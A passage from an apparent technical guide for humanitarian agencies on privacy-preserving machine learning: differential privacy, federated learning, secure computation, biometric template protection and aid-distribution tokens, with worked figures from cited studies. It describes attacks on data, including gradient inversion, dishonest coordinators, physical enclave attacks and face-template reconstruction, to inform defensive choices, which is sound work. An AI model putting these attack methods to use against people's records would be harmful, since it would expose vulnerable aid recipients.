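These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record and has the model file. With ε = 8, the guarantee alone doesn't stop the attacker from becoming almost certain.

The allowance δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. A method that published each record in full with probability δ would still meet the definition. With 9,000 records and a δ of 1/9,000, it would expose one person on average.

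Further analysis of the finished model cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, but privacy losses add up across releases based on the same data. Two models trained on the same survey, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of 2. The guarantee does not protect facts about a whole group, such as the ethnic make-up of a camp.

### DP-SGD step by step

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2016. It changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

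1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ*C* to the total for each parameter.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters one step.
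6. Update the privacy loss so far, and stop before it exceeds the planned ε.

The toy model that predicts a household's spending from its phone calls has a single parameter. If the slopes for four households are −18, −4, 6 and −2, their average is −4.5. Clipping with *C* = 10 changes the first slope to −10 and the average to −2.5. If σ is 1, the noise added to the total has a standard deviation of 10. Dividing by four reduces this to 2.5, which is as large as the average. With 400 households in the same proportions, the average is still −2.5, but the standard deviation of its noise falls to 0.025.

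Every setting has a cost:

| Setting | Benefit of raising it | Cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping limit *C* | Keeps more of the unusual records' influence | Adds more noise, because noise grows with *C* |
| Noise σ | Lowers ε | Lowers accuracy |
| Batch size | Makes the noise smaller after averaging | Takes more computation, and puts each record in more batches, which raises ε |
| Number of steps | Gives the model longer to learn | Raises ε |

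Computing a separate gradient for each record also takes more memory than ordinary training, which needs only the total.

The accounting in step 6 depends heavily on the size of the dataset, since a record can't influence a batch it isn't in. In a small experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), σ = 0.5 gave an ε of 30 and σ = 1 gave an ε of 6. Google reached an ε of 2 with σ at only 0.61 when it trained the language model VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The training text made about 13 billion sequences, so each had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any batch. In a survey the size of Togo's, with 8,915 people and batches of 500, the chance would be 1 in 18, and the agency would need much more noise for the same ε.

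VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average. After the gradients in a batch were averaged, the noise across the model's billion parameters had a length of about 4% of *C*, the maximum length of the average gradient. With a batch of 256, the noise would have been 76 times *C*, and the model would have learned almost nothing. Fine-tuning only a small part of a network reduces this problem because fewer parameters receive noise.

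### A record, a person or a household

The guarantee applies to whatever the trainer treats as one record. If an agency trains a model on visit notes with ε = 1 for each note, a woman with five notes has an effective ε of 5. An attacker who was 10% sure that she is in the data could then become as much as 94% sure. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people who appear most often, such as those with long medical or protection cases.

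VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is weaker for text that is repeated in its training data. Its ε of 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues treat copies of a sequence as separate units. Their sampling could include a document up to seven times, so a sequence that appeared seven times would have an ε of 14.

To protect a person, the agency has to combine all of her notes into one gradient before clipping. It also has to find the notes that mention her in other people's files, such as her sister's. Even then, the effective ε for facts that a family of five shares, such as its address, is 5 when each member's is 1. Treating the household as the unit avoids this, but each family then has fewer units to hide among and can influence the model only as much as a single record. For a register of families who live together, the household is still the better choice, because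 anyone who finds one member has probably found them all.

### Phone data in epidemics and displacement

Differential privacy can protect simple statistics as well as trained models. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023) applies it to daily tables of how many trips people make between regions. Relief agencies use these tables to see where people flee and where a disease may spread. The researchers counted a trip when a subscriber used a phone in one region and then in another. They added noise to each count, rounded the result, and replaced anything below 15 with zero.

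The noise came from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with a standard deviation of √2/ε. One extra trip moves the peak by one, which changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A planner can also choose ε based on the accuracy needed. For 95% confidence that noise changes a count by no more than 10, ε must be at least 0.285.

For the epidemic test, Kohli and colleagues used 305 days of records from 7.12 million subscribers in Afghanistan. They simulated a disease that first infected 1% of people in one place and then spread along the recorded trips. An imaginary policymaker intervened wherever estimated infections passed 20%. The table shows how often the noisy data led to the same decision as the original data, and what share of the original interventions still took place:

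| Where the disease began | Areas used | Same decision, ε = 0.1 | Same decision, ε = 0.5 | Same decision, ε = 1 | Interventions kept, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | 34 provinces | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Kabul | 421 districts | 83% | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Hirat | 34 provinces | 90% | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Hirat | 421 districts | 64% | 72% | 77% | 35% |

In the Hirat simulation, noisy district data missed about two thirds of the interventions. It gave the same decision as the data without noise 72% of the time, mainly because doing nothing was often correct. The same noise distorted Hirat's counts more than Kabul's because Hirat had 3,733 outgoing trips on an average day, compared with 18,602 in Kabul. The cut-off also contributed, since 97.8% of district pairs had fewer than 15 trips even before the researchers added noise. Only the provincial data is therefore good enough for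 this purpose.

The displacement test covered the week after the largest day of fighting in the 2015 battle of Kunduz, in Afghanistan, and the week after a 2008 earthquake near Lake Kivu, in Rwanda. With ε = 0.5, the private tables undercounted trips out of the Kunduz area by 2.5% at province level and 5.0% at district level. In Rwanda, the undercount was 8.3% with 30 districts and 7.4% with 416 smaller sectors. The tables were 90% to 100% accurate in identifying the three areas with the most departures. Raising ε to 1 slightly increased the Kunduz undercount, because the weaker noise lifted fewer low counts over the cut-off.

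In all of these results, the privacy guarantee covers only a single trip. Over the 305 days, the average Afghan subscriber made 14 trips between provinces and 52 between districts. With ε = 0.5 per trip, that subscriber's total privacy loss is 7 for provinces and 26 for districts. By the definition of differential privacy, a loss of 7 means an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, although Kohli and colleagues interpret it as letting an attacker learn at most seven times as much. One subscriber in 20 made 251 or more trips between districts, so their total loss exceeds 125 and they have no useful guarantee. These subscribers might be lorry drivers or families repeatedly displaced by the fighting.

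The researchers also tried protecting people by keeping at most *T* of each subscriber's trips per day and adding *T* times as much noise. With *T* = 6, the provincial undercount for Kunduz rose from 2.5% to 18%, though accuracy for the top three areas was still 86%. In Rwanda the undercount fell from 8.3% to 4.9%, probably because the extra noise lifted more small counts over the cut-off. Even this version protects only one day of a person's travel. Over a week, ε adds up to 3.5, and an attacker who was 10% sure of a guess about someone can become 79% sure.

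### Decisions about individuals in Togo and Nigeria

An aid programme needs to distinguish one applicant from another, but differential privacy limits how well it can do so. Suppose Ama is poor enough to qualify and Kofi is not. If a private copy of the data looks much the same whether it contains her phone use or his, the programme can't reliably tell which of them to pay. With δ = 0, the probability of getting both decisions right is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4.

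Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, proposed a weaker guarantee than ordinary differential privacy for a phone company that gives subscribers' data to a humanitarian programme. They scaled each person's measures of phone use so that any two people are at most a distance of 2 apart. Their guarantee has to hide only differences up to a distance *B*, rather than the difference between any two people, so the programme can still distinguish someone who rarely calls from a heavy user. With *B* = 2, the two guarantees are the same.

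Their algorithm randomly combines each person's measures into 10,000 new values and adds noise in proportion to *B*. It then converts these values back to the original measures, using a noisy summary of how the measures vary together. The programme trains its model on the result.

In the Togo test, the model used ten measures of phone use from about 4,200 surveyed subscribers. The poorest 29% by predicted consumption qualified for aid, and the researchers scaled the number of errors to a population of 4.95 million adults. The Nigerian test used 15 measures from 20,788 applicants for loans of about $10. For comparison, the researchers tried *k*-anonymity, which makes each record identical to at least *k* − 1 others. They set *k* to 2.

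| Method | Togo: extra poor people excluded | Nigeria: fall in the lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-anonymity | 240,000 | 476% |
| Ordinary differential privacy | 115,000 (ε ≈ 4) | 430% (ε ≈ 3) |
| Targeted version | 2,000 (*B* = 0.25, ε ≈ 4) | 12% (*B* = 0.1, ε ≈ 3) |

The 115,000 people are about 8% of those who should have qualified in Togo. The Nigerian figures depend on harsher assumptions. Kohli and Blumenstock treated the lender's credit score as correct and assumed that high-risk borrowers repay nothing, so each mistaken loan was very costly.

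The targeted version loses little accuracy because it guarantees much less privacy. It protected well against an attacker trying to isolate one person's record in the Togo data, scoring only 12.6% below ordinary differential privacy. Against an attacker trying to tell which of two candidate records went into the data, it scored 6.7%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary differential privacy. By the researchers' conversion formula, *B* = 0.25 and ε ≈ 4 correspond to an ordinary ε of 32 with δ = 1, the maximum, at which differential privacy gives no guarantee.

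A phone company could reasonably use the targeted version to make casual snooping by programme staff harder, but it should not rely on it against an armed group that already knows a good deal about someone's phone use. Kohli and Blumenstock point out that if the company and the programme can share survey answers, they could instead train the model with differential privacy and then apply it to the original phone data. This protects the people in the survey without adding noise to each applicant's own data, but whoever computes the scores still needs access to that data.

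### Large language models

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The recent posts on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page, which run to 2 October 2026, include no successor, though another developer may have released a larger one.

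Sinha and colleagues ran the usual 50-token completion test on about a million training passages, allowing for small differences. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. They also compared its scores with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and of GPT-2, released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
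| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Some of the gap may come from other improvements in Gemma 3, since VaultGemma followed the older Gemma 2 recipe. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

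An agency would more often use differential privacy to fine-tune an existing model, because VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover any case files the agency adds. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. They then had the model write articles from the titles and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. For topics in AI that were mostly new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, where the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

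The model still wrote about them fluently. Private training spread its predictions over more possible words, some of them wrong, and the model invented details instead of leaving them out. In a case-file assistant, an invented detail could send a caseworker to the wrong shelter. This is another reason to have the assistant retrieve facts from the files rather than learn them in training.

### Checking a claimed guarantee

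A membership attack can show that a claimed ε is false. By the definition, the true-positive rate (TPR) of any attack is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranged, this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of an ordinary image classifier's training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring δ, that implies an ε of at least ln(8.4/0.1), or about 4.4. This result would disprove a claim that the classifier had an ε of 2.

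The tester has to allow for chance. If the attack flags 84 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members, the true rates could be as close as about 7% and 0.5%, so the tester can conclude only that ε is at least 2.7. Even if the attack classifies all 2,000 records correctly, the tester can conclude only that ε is at least about 5.8. An audit of this size therefore can't disprove a claimed ε of 8, even if the noise generator was switched off.

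An attack can also succeed without any leakage. Kohli and colleagues tried to infer from the Afghan provincial tables whether a given subscriber had travelled that day. The attack had an AUC of 0.643 on the original tables and 0.628 on tables with ε = 0.1. Differential privacy limits the AUC for a single trip to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or about 0.525 at ε = 0.1, so the subscriber's own trips could account for 0.628 only if he made at least six in a day. The attack probably worked because he tends to travel on the same days as everyone else.

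An audit should also test repeated records. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a design that an agency could copy. It plants secrets 1, 10 and 50 times in the fine-tuning data of small language models, including VaultGemma, and trains the models on that data with ε at 3, 5 and 8.

Many software mistakes can make a claimed ε false without affecting the model's accuracy, so a reviewer should read the code too. If a program clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, one unusual record can dominate the batch. The usual accounting assumes that records enter each batch at random, but most training programs shuffle the data and work through it in order. Sinha and colleagues built random sampling into their data loader for this reason. When a program splits a batch into parts, the noise in the parts has to add up to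 the right amount. The guarantee also fails if the random numbers are predictable.

A vendor's privacy claim can also be true but incomplete, since trying several settings on the real data and keeping the best one leaks information that the reported ε may leave out. Kohli and colleagues suggest using data from before the programme to choose ε. A vendor should therefore state the unit that ε protects, the value of δ, how the training code draws its batches, and every other release from the same data. The US standards institute NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such claims (Special Publication 800-226), and an agency can ask a vendor to answer them point by point.

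### Small groups and large values of ε

Critics object that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this case in their 2019 paper *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*, which Ramesh and colleagues cite. The effect follows from the way DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise. Suppose 60 of 9,000 surveyed households belong to a minority. A batch of 500 contains about three of them, and together they can move the parameters by at most 3*C*, while the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of *C* when σ = 1. If the model predicts these households badly, their gradients are also longer, so clipping shortens them more.

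The results from Hirat fit this explanation, and so does an experiment in which Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Neither study compared ethnic groups or types of household, so the agency won't know the size of the loss for a real minority until it measures it.

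Training without noise would also be unfair to these households, because membership attacks most easily identify unusual records. The agency can survey more minority households, and with 600 instead of 60, a batch would contain about 31 of them. If the private model still makes many more errors for these households than one trained without noise, staff should assess them in person.

Developers also face the opposite pressure, to raise ε to restore accuracy. Defenders of large values argue that the guarantee assumes a worst-case attacker, who knows every other record and sees every step of training, and that real attackers are far less successful. Google's pandemic mobility reports depended on an argument of this kind, since Kohli and colleagues put the reports' privacy loss at 2.64 a day, or a total of 805 over 305 days. Clipping and noise limit each record's influence at any ε, and Carlini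 and colleagues found that no other defence they tried eliminated memorisation.

At ε = 8, the proof does not rule out an attack that finds every member and wrongly flags only one non-member in 3,000. Any further protection depends on the attacker being weaker than the proof assumes, which an agency can estimate only by auditing the model. Relying on this is reasonable for a poverty scorer that outsiders can't query and whose survey reveals little by itself. It is much less reasonable for a model trained on a register of former fighters, because an armed group might seize the model file along with most of the register, and would then be close to the worst-case attacker. For that register, the agency should require an ε of 1 or less for each person, counted over every release. If the model is too inaccurate at that level, the agency should not train on the register at all.

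## Training and matching without pooling or exposing the data

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals, but somebody still has to hold the records in readable form to train it. If several agencies pool their registers, they create a single database that an armed group could steal. Federated learning lets them train a model together while each keeps its own records. Related methods let computers compare faces or fingerprints without storing readable copies. An agency that uses these methods still has to trust someone, such as a chip manufacturer or two offices that must not share what they hold.

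### One round of federated learning

Suppose three agencies want to train a joint poverty model. A coordinator runs the training in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends the current parameters to each agency.
2. Each agency computes a gradient from a batch of its own records, or takes several training steps.
3. Each agency returns the gradient, or the change in the parameters. This is its update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, changes the model accordingly and starts the next round.

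The coordinator never receives a record, but an update can reveal one. Suppose a unit in the network's first layer computes *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. If *c* is the gradient (slope) of the loss with respect to *z*, the gradients for the two weights are *cx*₁ and *cx*₂, and the gradient for the bias *b* is *c*. The coordinator can therefore recover *x*₁ and *x*₂ by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. If the weight gradients are 0.6 and 0.2 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the result is (3, 1), which might mean a household with three children and one adult.

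A batch mixes several records. Suppose a second household, with five children and two adults, adds 0.5 and 0.2 to the weight gradients and 0.1 to the bias gradient. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient then gives (3.67, 1.33), which describes neither household. But many units output zero for some inputs, and those inputs add nothing to the unit's gradient. If another unit responds only to the second household, the same division for that unit gives (5, 2). The coordinator can then calculate from its own copy of the model what that household added to the first unit's gradients, subtract it, and recover (3, 1) from the remainder.

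### How much an update gives away

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeated this subtraction until no unit responded to only one of the remaining records. They recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, along with their labels, without interfering in the training. They also recovered all 64 records in a batch from a table of numbers, which is closer to a household survey than photographs are.

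The attack works only if the first layer connects every input to every unit, as is common in networks for survey data but not for images, and the update comes from a single gradient. The experiments used a small network with random starting parameters and high-precision arithmetic. An agency that takes several training steps before sending an update, or rounds its numbers, should be harder to attack this way.

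For deeper networks, attackers usually guess an input, compute its gradient, and adjust the guess until that gradient resembles the real one. Researchers have extended this approach to large batches, several rounds of updates and language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). Keeping the batch size secret may not help much, since Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, found that moderately overestimating it generally did not weaken an attack based on the first kind of arithmetic.

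Modern image models seem to resist attacks by guessing. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) found that reconstructing images from model updates was improbable even with one image per batch. Of three object detectors tested, only the smallest became vulnerable, and only with an unusual training setting. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, though they strengthened the standard attack before concluding that it failed. They assumed that the coordinator follows the rules and has no separate model of what the images should look like.

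Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the exchanged parameters might expose patients' data, and the project was not extended. They present this as an example of how uncertainty about the risk can end a useful project. But the project used tables of patient data, not images, so their results don't show that the regulator was too cautious.

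A dishonest coordinator can recover more by changing the model before sending it out. It might add a layer designed to separate the records, or set the parameters so that each unit responds to only a few records. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered more than 90% of records in batches of several hundred by adjusting mainly the biases. Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that participants can detect such changes, but participants have to look for them. At a minimum, agencies should agree on the starting model and compare hashes of the model each receives in every round.

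### Hiding each update in a total

Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the total of the updates without showing any single one. Suppose offices A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 20 for A and B, 11 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. One office in the pair adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 5 + 20 + 11 = 36
- B sends 7 − 20 + 6 = −7
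- C sends 3 − 11 − 6 = −14

The masks cancel, and the total is 15. In a real system, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit so that each masked value looks random. If C disconnects before sending, its masks no longer cancel, so the others need a way to reconstruct them.

The total can still leak information about the records. If ten offices each send a gradient from 12 records, the total is equivalent to the gradient of one batch of 120, which is within the range that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked. A coordinator who knows which offices took part in each round may also be able to separate their updates, as *Images in Motion?* (2025) points out. *Ares* (a 2026 paper on gradient attacks, not the earlier one of that name) describes how a dishonest coordinator could send each office a differently altered model so that their gradients don't mix. Each office therefore needs to clip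 its gradients and add noise, as in DP-SGD, before it masks them.

Masks also make poisoning harder to detect. If C sends 300 instead of 3, a coordinator who sees the updates can reject it. With masks, the coordinator sees only a total of 312 and can't tell which office caused it. C can attach a cryptographic proof that its update is below a limit. This rules out 300, but C could still nudge the model a little in every round towards scoring one minority as less poor. The coordinator can instead divide 60 offices into 12 groups and compare the group totals, but then each office's update is hidden among only five.

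For a few agencies that know one another, exposing records is probably the greater danger, so they should keep the masks. Each agency should also test the joint model on data it held back from training and measure the results for small groups separately.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Three other methods protect data during a calculation. With **homomorphic encryption**, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers, and whoever has the key decrypts only the result. With **secret sharing**, two parties each hold a random-looking part of every number. If the secret is 52, one might hold 17 and the other 35. They calculate by exchanging scrambled messages, without learning each other's parts. A **trusted execution environment**, or enclave, is an area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator.

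| Method | What the agency must trust | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The key holder and the data holder do not combine what they have | Heavy computation | A thief with the key and the data can read everything |
| Secret sharing | The two parties do not combine their parts | A great deal of communication | A thief with both parts can read everything |
| Enclave | The manufacturer, the code and the machine's physical security | Little more than ordinary computing | A flaw or physical attack can expose everything on one machine |

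In autumn 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker inserts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50. The processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore learn secrets by watching for repeats, or replay old ciphertext. Together, the attacks worked on Intel and AMD server processors. Both companies consider such attacks outside what their enclaves are designed to resist.

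An enclave in a guarded building can still protect data from people who break in over the network, but an agency should not rely on one in a computer that an armed group might carry away. The group could take the machine to someone with the right skills, start it, and let the enclave load its data into memory. Wiping the machine remotely won't help if nobody connects it to a network. Keeping the decryption key at headquarters and sending it only while the office is operating would be safer, though this doesn't protect a machine seized while it is running.

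### Finding duplicates without a readable register

*Janus* uses all three methods to detect duplicate registrations. EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) designed it with the ICRC, whose programmes typically support 1,000 to 10,000 people and occasionally 100,000. The ICRC needed a system that works without identity papers and almost never turns away a new applicant. The system may reveal only whether the applicant is already registered. An intruder who breaks into one office should learn nothing, and anyone who seizes a registration desk should be unable to search the register without the ICRC's help. The data should stay protected for 20 to 30 years, since fingerprints and irises last a lifetime.

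The ICRC's policy of keeping templates on recipients' own devices can't prevent double registration, because someone trying to register twice would leave the first device at home. Janus instead divides the work between the registration desk and a second office, such as headquarters in Geneva. The desk scans the applicant, and the two offices together check whether the applicant is already registered. If the applicant is new, the desk adds the template to the register in protected form. In either case, the desk then deletes the scan.

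The three versions protect the register differently:

- With **secret sharing**, each office stores one random-looking part of every template. The offices can replace the parts regularly, so that an old part stolen from one is useless with a new part stolen from the other.
- With **homomorphic encryption**, the desk stores encrypted templates and the second office has the key. The desk computes the encrypted distance from the new scan to every template and hides each distance with a random number before sending it for decryption. The offices then use secret sharing to check whether any distance is below the cut-off.
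- With an **enclave**, the desk stores the templates inside the enclave, which searches them only if the second office has signed the request. The second office signs without seeing the scan.

EdalatNejad and colleagues measured the cost of one check on an ordinary laptop:

| Version and scan | People in the register | Computing time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing, two irises | 1,000 | 39 seconds | 0.93 GiB |
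| Secret sharing, four fingerprints | 1,000 | 52 seconds | 2.36 GiB |
| Homomorphic encryption, two irises | 8,000 | 40 seconds | 56 MiB |
| Homomorphic encryption, four fingerprints | 8,000 | 4.4 seconds | 155 MiB |
| Enclave | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 1 KiB |

They recommend homomorphic encryption for large programmes and secret sharing for small ones. However, the times do not account for slow connections. At 10 megabits a second, exchanging 155 MiB takes more than two minutes, so the fingerprint check would take longer overall than the iris check. With 100,000 people, each fingerprint check would need about 1.9 GiB, which is impractical in most field offices.

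The enclave version is fast enough for any of these programmes, but the 2025 attacks undermine its main protection. If an armed group seizes the desk, headquarters can refuse to sign requests, but the group can still try to read the templates from memory. The laptop in the tests had an older kind of memory encryption. Intel has since dropped this enclave technology from its consumer processors, so a new installation would probably need a server processor of the kind the attacks targeted.

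No real fingerprints or irises went into the tests, which used random data of the right size. The error rates are therefore calculations. If comparing two strangers gives a false match with probability *p*, the chance that a register of *N* people wrongly flags a new applicant is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a false-match rate *p* of 0.01% and 10,000 people on the register, a new applicant has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged as a duplicate. Janus therefore treats an applicant as a duplicate only if every scan matches. If four fingerprints each have a false-match rate of 1% and the errors are independent, all four match a given stranger once in 100 million comparisons. The register then wrongly flags one new applicant in 10,000, which is the target rate. Two irises with a false-match rate of 0.01% each give the same result.

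This rule also makes cheating easier, because an applicant who spoils one fingerprint avoids the match. If each of the four fingers fails to match 2% of the time, the system could miss up to 8% of honest repeat scans. Accepting three matches out of four would catch more cheats but wrongly flag about 4% of new applicants. Errors may not be independent, since a farmer's worn skin or a dusty scanner affects all four fingers.

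Staff also can't see which record matched, so they have no earlier photograph to compare with the applicant. The agency would need another way to review a disputed match, such as a second scan and a visit to the community. Someone who seizes a working desk can also check captured people one by one until headquarters finds out and cuts the connection.

### Collecting aid without a central list

Janus checks people when they register. The token system that Wang and colleagues designed with the ICRC controls what happens afterwards, when households collect their rations. Each household gets one or more smart cards, or uses its own phone, and this token stores the household's entitlement and a secret number *k*. The distribution station needs no list of names and no internet connection:

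1. The station sends the token the number of the current round and a list of cancelled tokens.
2. The token checks that it has not been cancelled and that the round is not an old one.
3. It combines *k* with the round number to produce a tag, then sends the tag with the entitlement and a proof that both are genuine.
4. The station checks the proof, refuses any tag it has already received in this round, and hands over the goods.

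Every card in a household has the same *k*, so if a mother and son both try to collect in March, their tags are identical. In April the tag is different, so the station can't tell that the same family has returned. The station also can't make a card reproduce an earlier tag by sending it an old round number.

Auditors need to know how much the station gave out, but not to whom. The token therefore seals each amount *m* with a random number *r* in a commitment, *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public. Multiplying two commitments adds the amounts inside them:

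*g*^(*m*₁) *h*^(*r*₁) × *g*^(*m*₂) *h*^(*r*₂) = *g*^(*m*₁+*m*₂) *h*^(*r*₁+*r*₂)

The station reveals only the totals, and the auditor checks that they fit the product of all the commitments. Comparing the total with the warehouse records then shows whether goods are missing.

The smart cards are simpler than the phones but depend on their hardware being secure. All the cards carry the same signing key, so a thief who extracted it from one card could forge entitlements for anyone. The agency would lose food, but the recipients' identities would not be revealed. People can install any software on a phone, so the phone version uses cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware. These proofs get longer as more tokens are cancelled. If a household can use two stations, the stations also have to exchange tags to prevent it from collecting the same entitlement at both.

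### Protecting faces and fingerprints on a phone

Some agencies can't rely on a connection to headquarters, so they store face templates on field staff's phones. An attacker who steals a template can use it to generate a face that may resemble the person or fool the matcher. To do this, the attacker runs many public photographs through the face-recognition network that produced the template, trains a second network to reproduce each photograph from its template, and then runs the stolen template through the second network. Agencies should therefore protect templates as carefully as photographs.

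In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit biometrics company Simprints, the Idiap research institute and the ICRC, looked for a way to protect templates on cheap phones. They wanted open-source software that works offline with different kinds of biometrics, doesn't reduce accuracy, and lets staff replace a stolen template. It also had to prevent anyone from linking two protected templates of the same person. They assumed that a thief would get every secret stored on the phone. This ruled out homomorphic encryption, since the thief would also get the key, and it was too slow as well.

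They chose a method called PolyProtect. It takes seven numbers *v* from the template and combines them into one:

*p* = *c*₁*v*₁^(*e*₁) + *c*₂*v*₂^(*e*₂) + … + *c*₇*v*₇^(*e*₇)

The coefficients *c* and exponents *e* are random and different for each person. The method repeats the calculation for successive groups of numbers along the template. If the groups don't overlap, the 512 original numbers become 74, and a thief who knows *c* and *e* has 74 equations for 512 unknowns. If successive groups share six numbers, the thief has 506 equations, which are much easier to solve.

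The researchers tested faces on photographs of 942 people from a project in Ethiopia. The equal error rate in the table is the rate at the cut-off where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The last two columns show how often an attacker who had the secrets recovered a template good enough to pass, with cut-offs that allow false-match rates of 0.01% and 0.1%:

| Numbers shared by neighbouring groups | Equal error rate | Right person ranked first in a search | Reversed, strict cut-off | Reversed, looser cut-off |
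|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.35% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 0 | 0.83% | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.62% | 96.5% | 0% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.55% | 97.4% | 0.83% | 34.6% |
| 6 | 0.45% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

An overlap of four or less is therefore the sensible choice for faces. The attack succeeds more often if the thief has several protected versions of the same template, so an agency that replaces stolen templates should use a smaller overlap.

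The lower equal error rates come partly from the secret numbers, which work rather like a password. They apply when the phone uses the secrets of the person making the identity claim. If an impostor has the victim's secrets, the rate at an overlap of four rises to 1.51%, slightly worse than with no protection. The fingerprint results, from 119 people in Ghana, depend almost entirely on the secrets. The unprotected matcher had an equal error rate of 40.2%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. PolyProtect reduced it to between 6% and 7%, but it returned to about 40% when the secrets were stolen. That fingerprint matcher isn't ready for use with or without protection.

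The secrets don't help in a search for duplicates, because the phone has to try each person's secret in turn. The relevant face results are therefore those for stolen secrets, where the system found 92% of true matches at a false-match rate of 0.01% and an overlap of four. With that false-match rate and a register of 10,000 people, the formula for Janus implies that 63% of new applicants would be wrongly flagged. The system is better suited to confirming that a person collecting aid is the one who registered than to finding duplicates.

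### What an agency would still need

All these results come from prototypes and recorded or simulated data, and nobody yet knows whether Janus's calculated error rates hold for worn fingers and dusty scanners. An agency would first need a field trial with the people and equipment it plans to use. The trial should measure how many honest applicants the system turns away, how long they queue, and what staff do when it fails. It should also include volunteers who try to register twice by spoiling one scan.

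**Offline matching** makes data harder to protect if a phone is seized. Janus needs a connection for every check, so headquarters can stop searches by cutting it. A phone that matches offline can also be used by whoever steals it. PolyProtect makes it hard to reconstruct a face, but an armed group with the phone and its secrets could still photograph a prisoner and search for him. Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* that processing data on a device gives no protection if somebody takes the device. An agency that must work offline should put only one distribution site's templates on each phone and delete them when the distribution ends.

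The agency also needs **staff to maintain the system**, who install patches, replace keys and lost cards, and respond when a desk reports that it is under attack. The two offices in Janus must have different administrators, because one person with access to both could read the register. An agency that struggles to patch its servers on time probably can't manage this alone, but a vendor hired to run both offices could also read the register.

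Some programmes can avoid the work of protecting biometric data by not using biometrics. Woodruff and colleagues note that in refugee camps, a simple code may work well enough for distributing food and cash, with less risk than iris scans. If a programme lasts a month and few people register twice, providing the extra rations will probably cost less than any of these systems and won't create biometric templates that could be stolen.

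## Preventing a model from being copied

Encryption can protect a model's file, but anyone who can query the model may be able to build a copy from its answers. A company that sells access to a model loses money when this happens, while an aid agency faces other risks. Someone who copies an eligibility model can test answers on the copy until one set qualifies for aid. A copied face matcher gives an attacker white-box access, which makes adversarial photographs much easier to compute.

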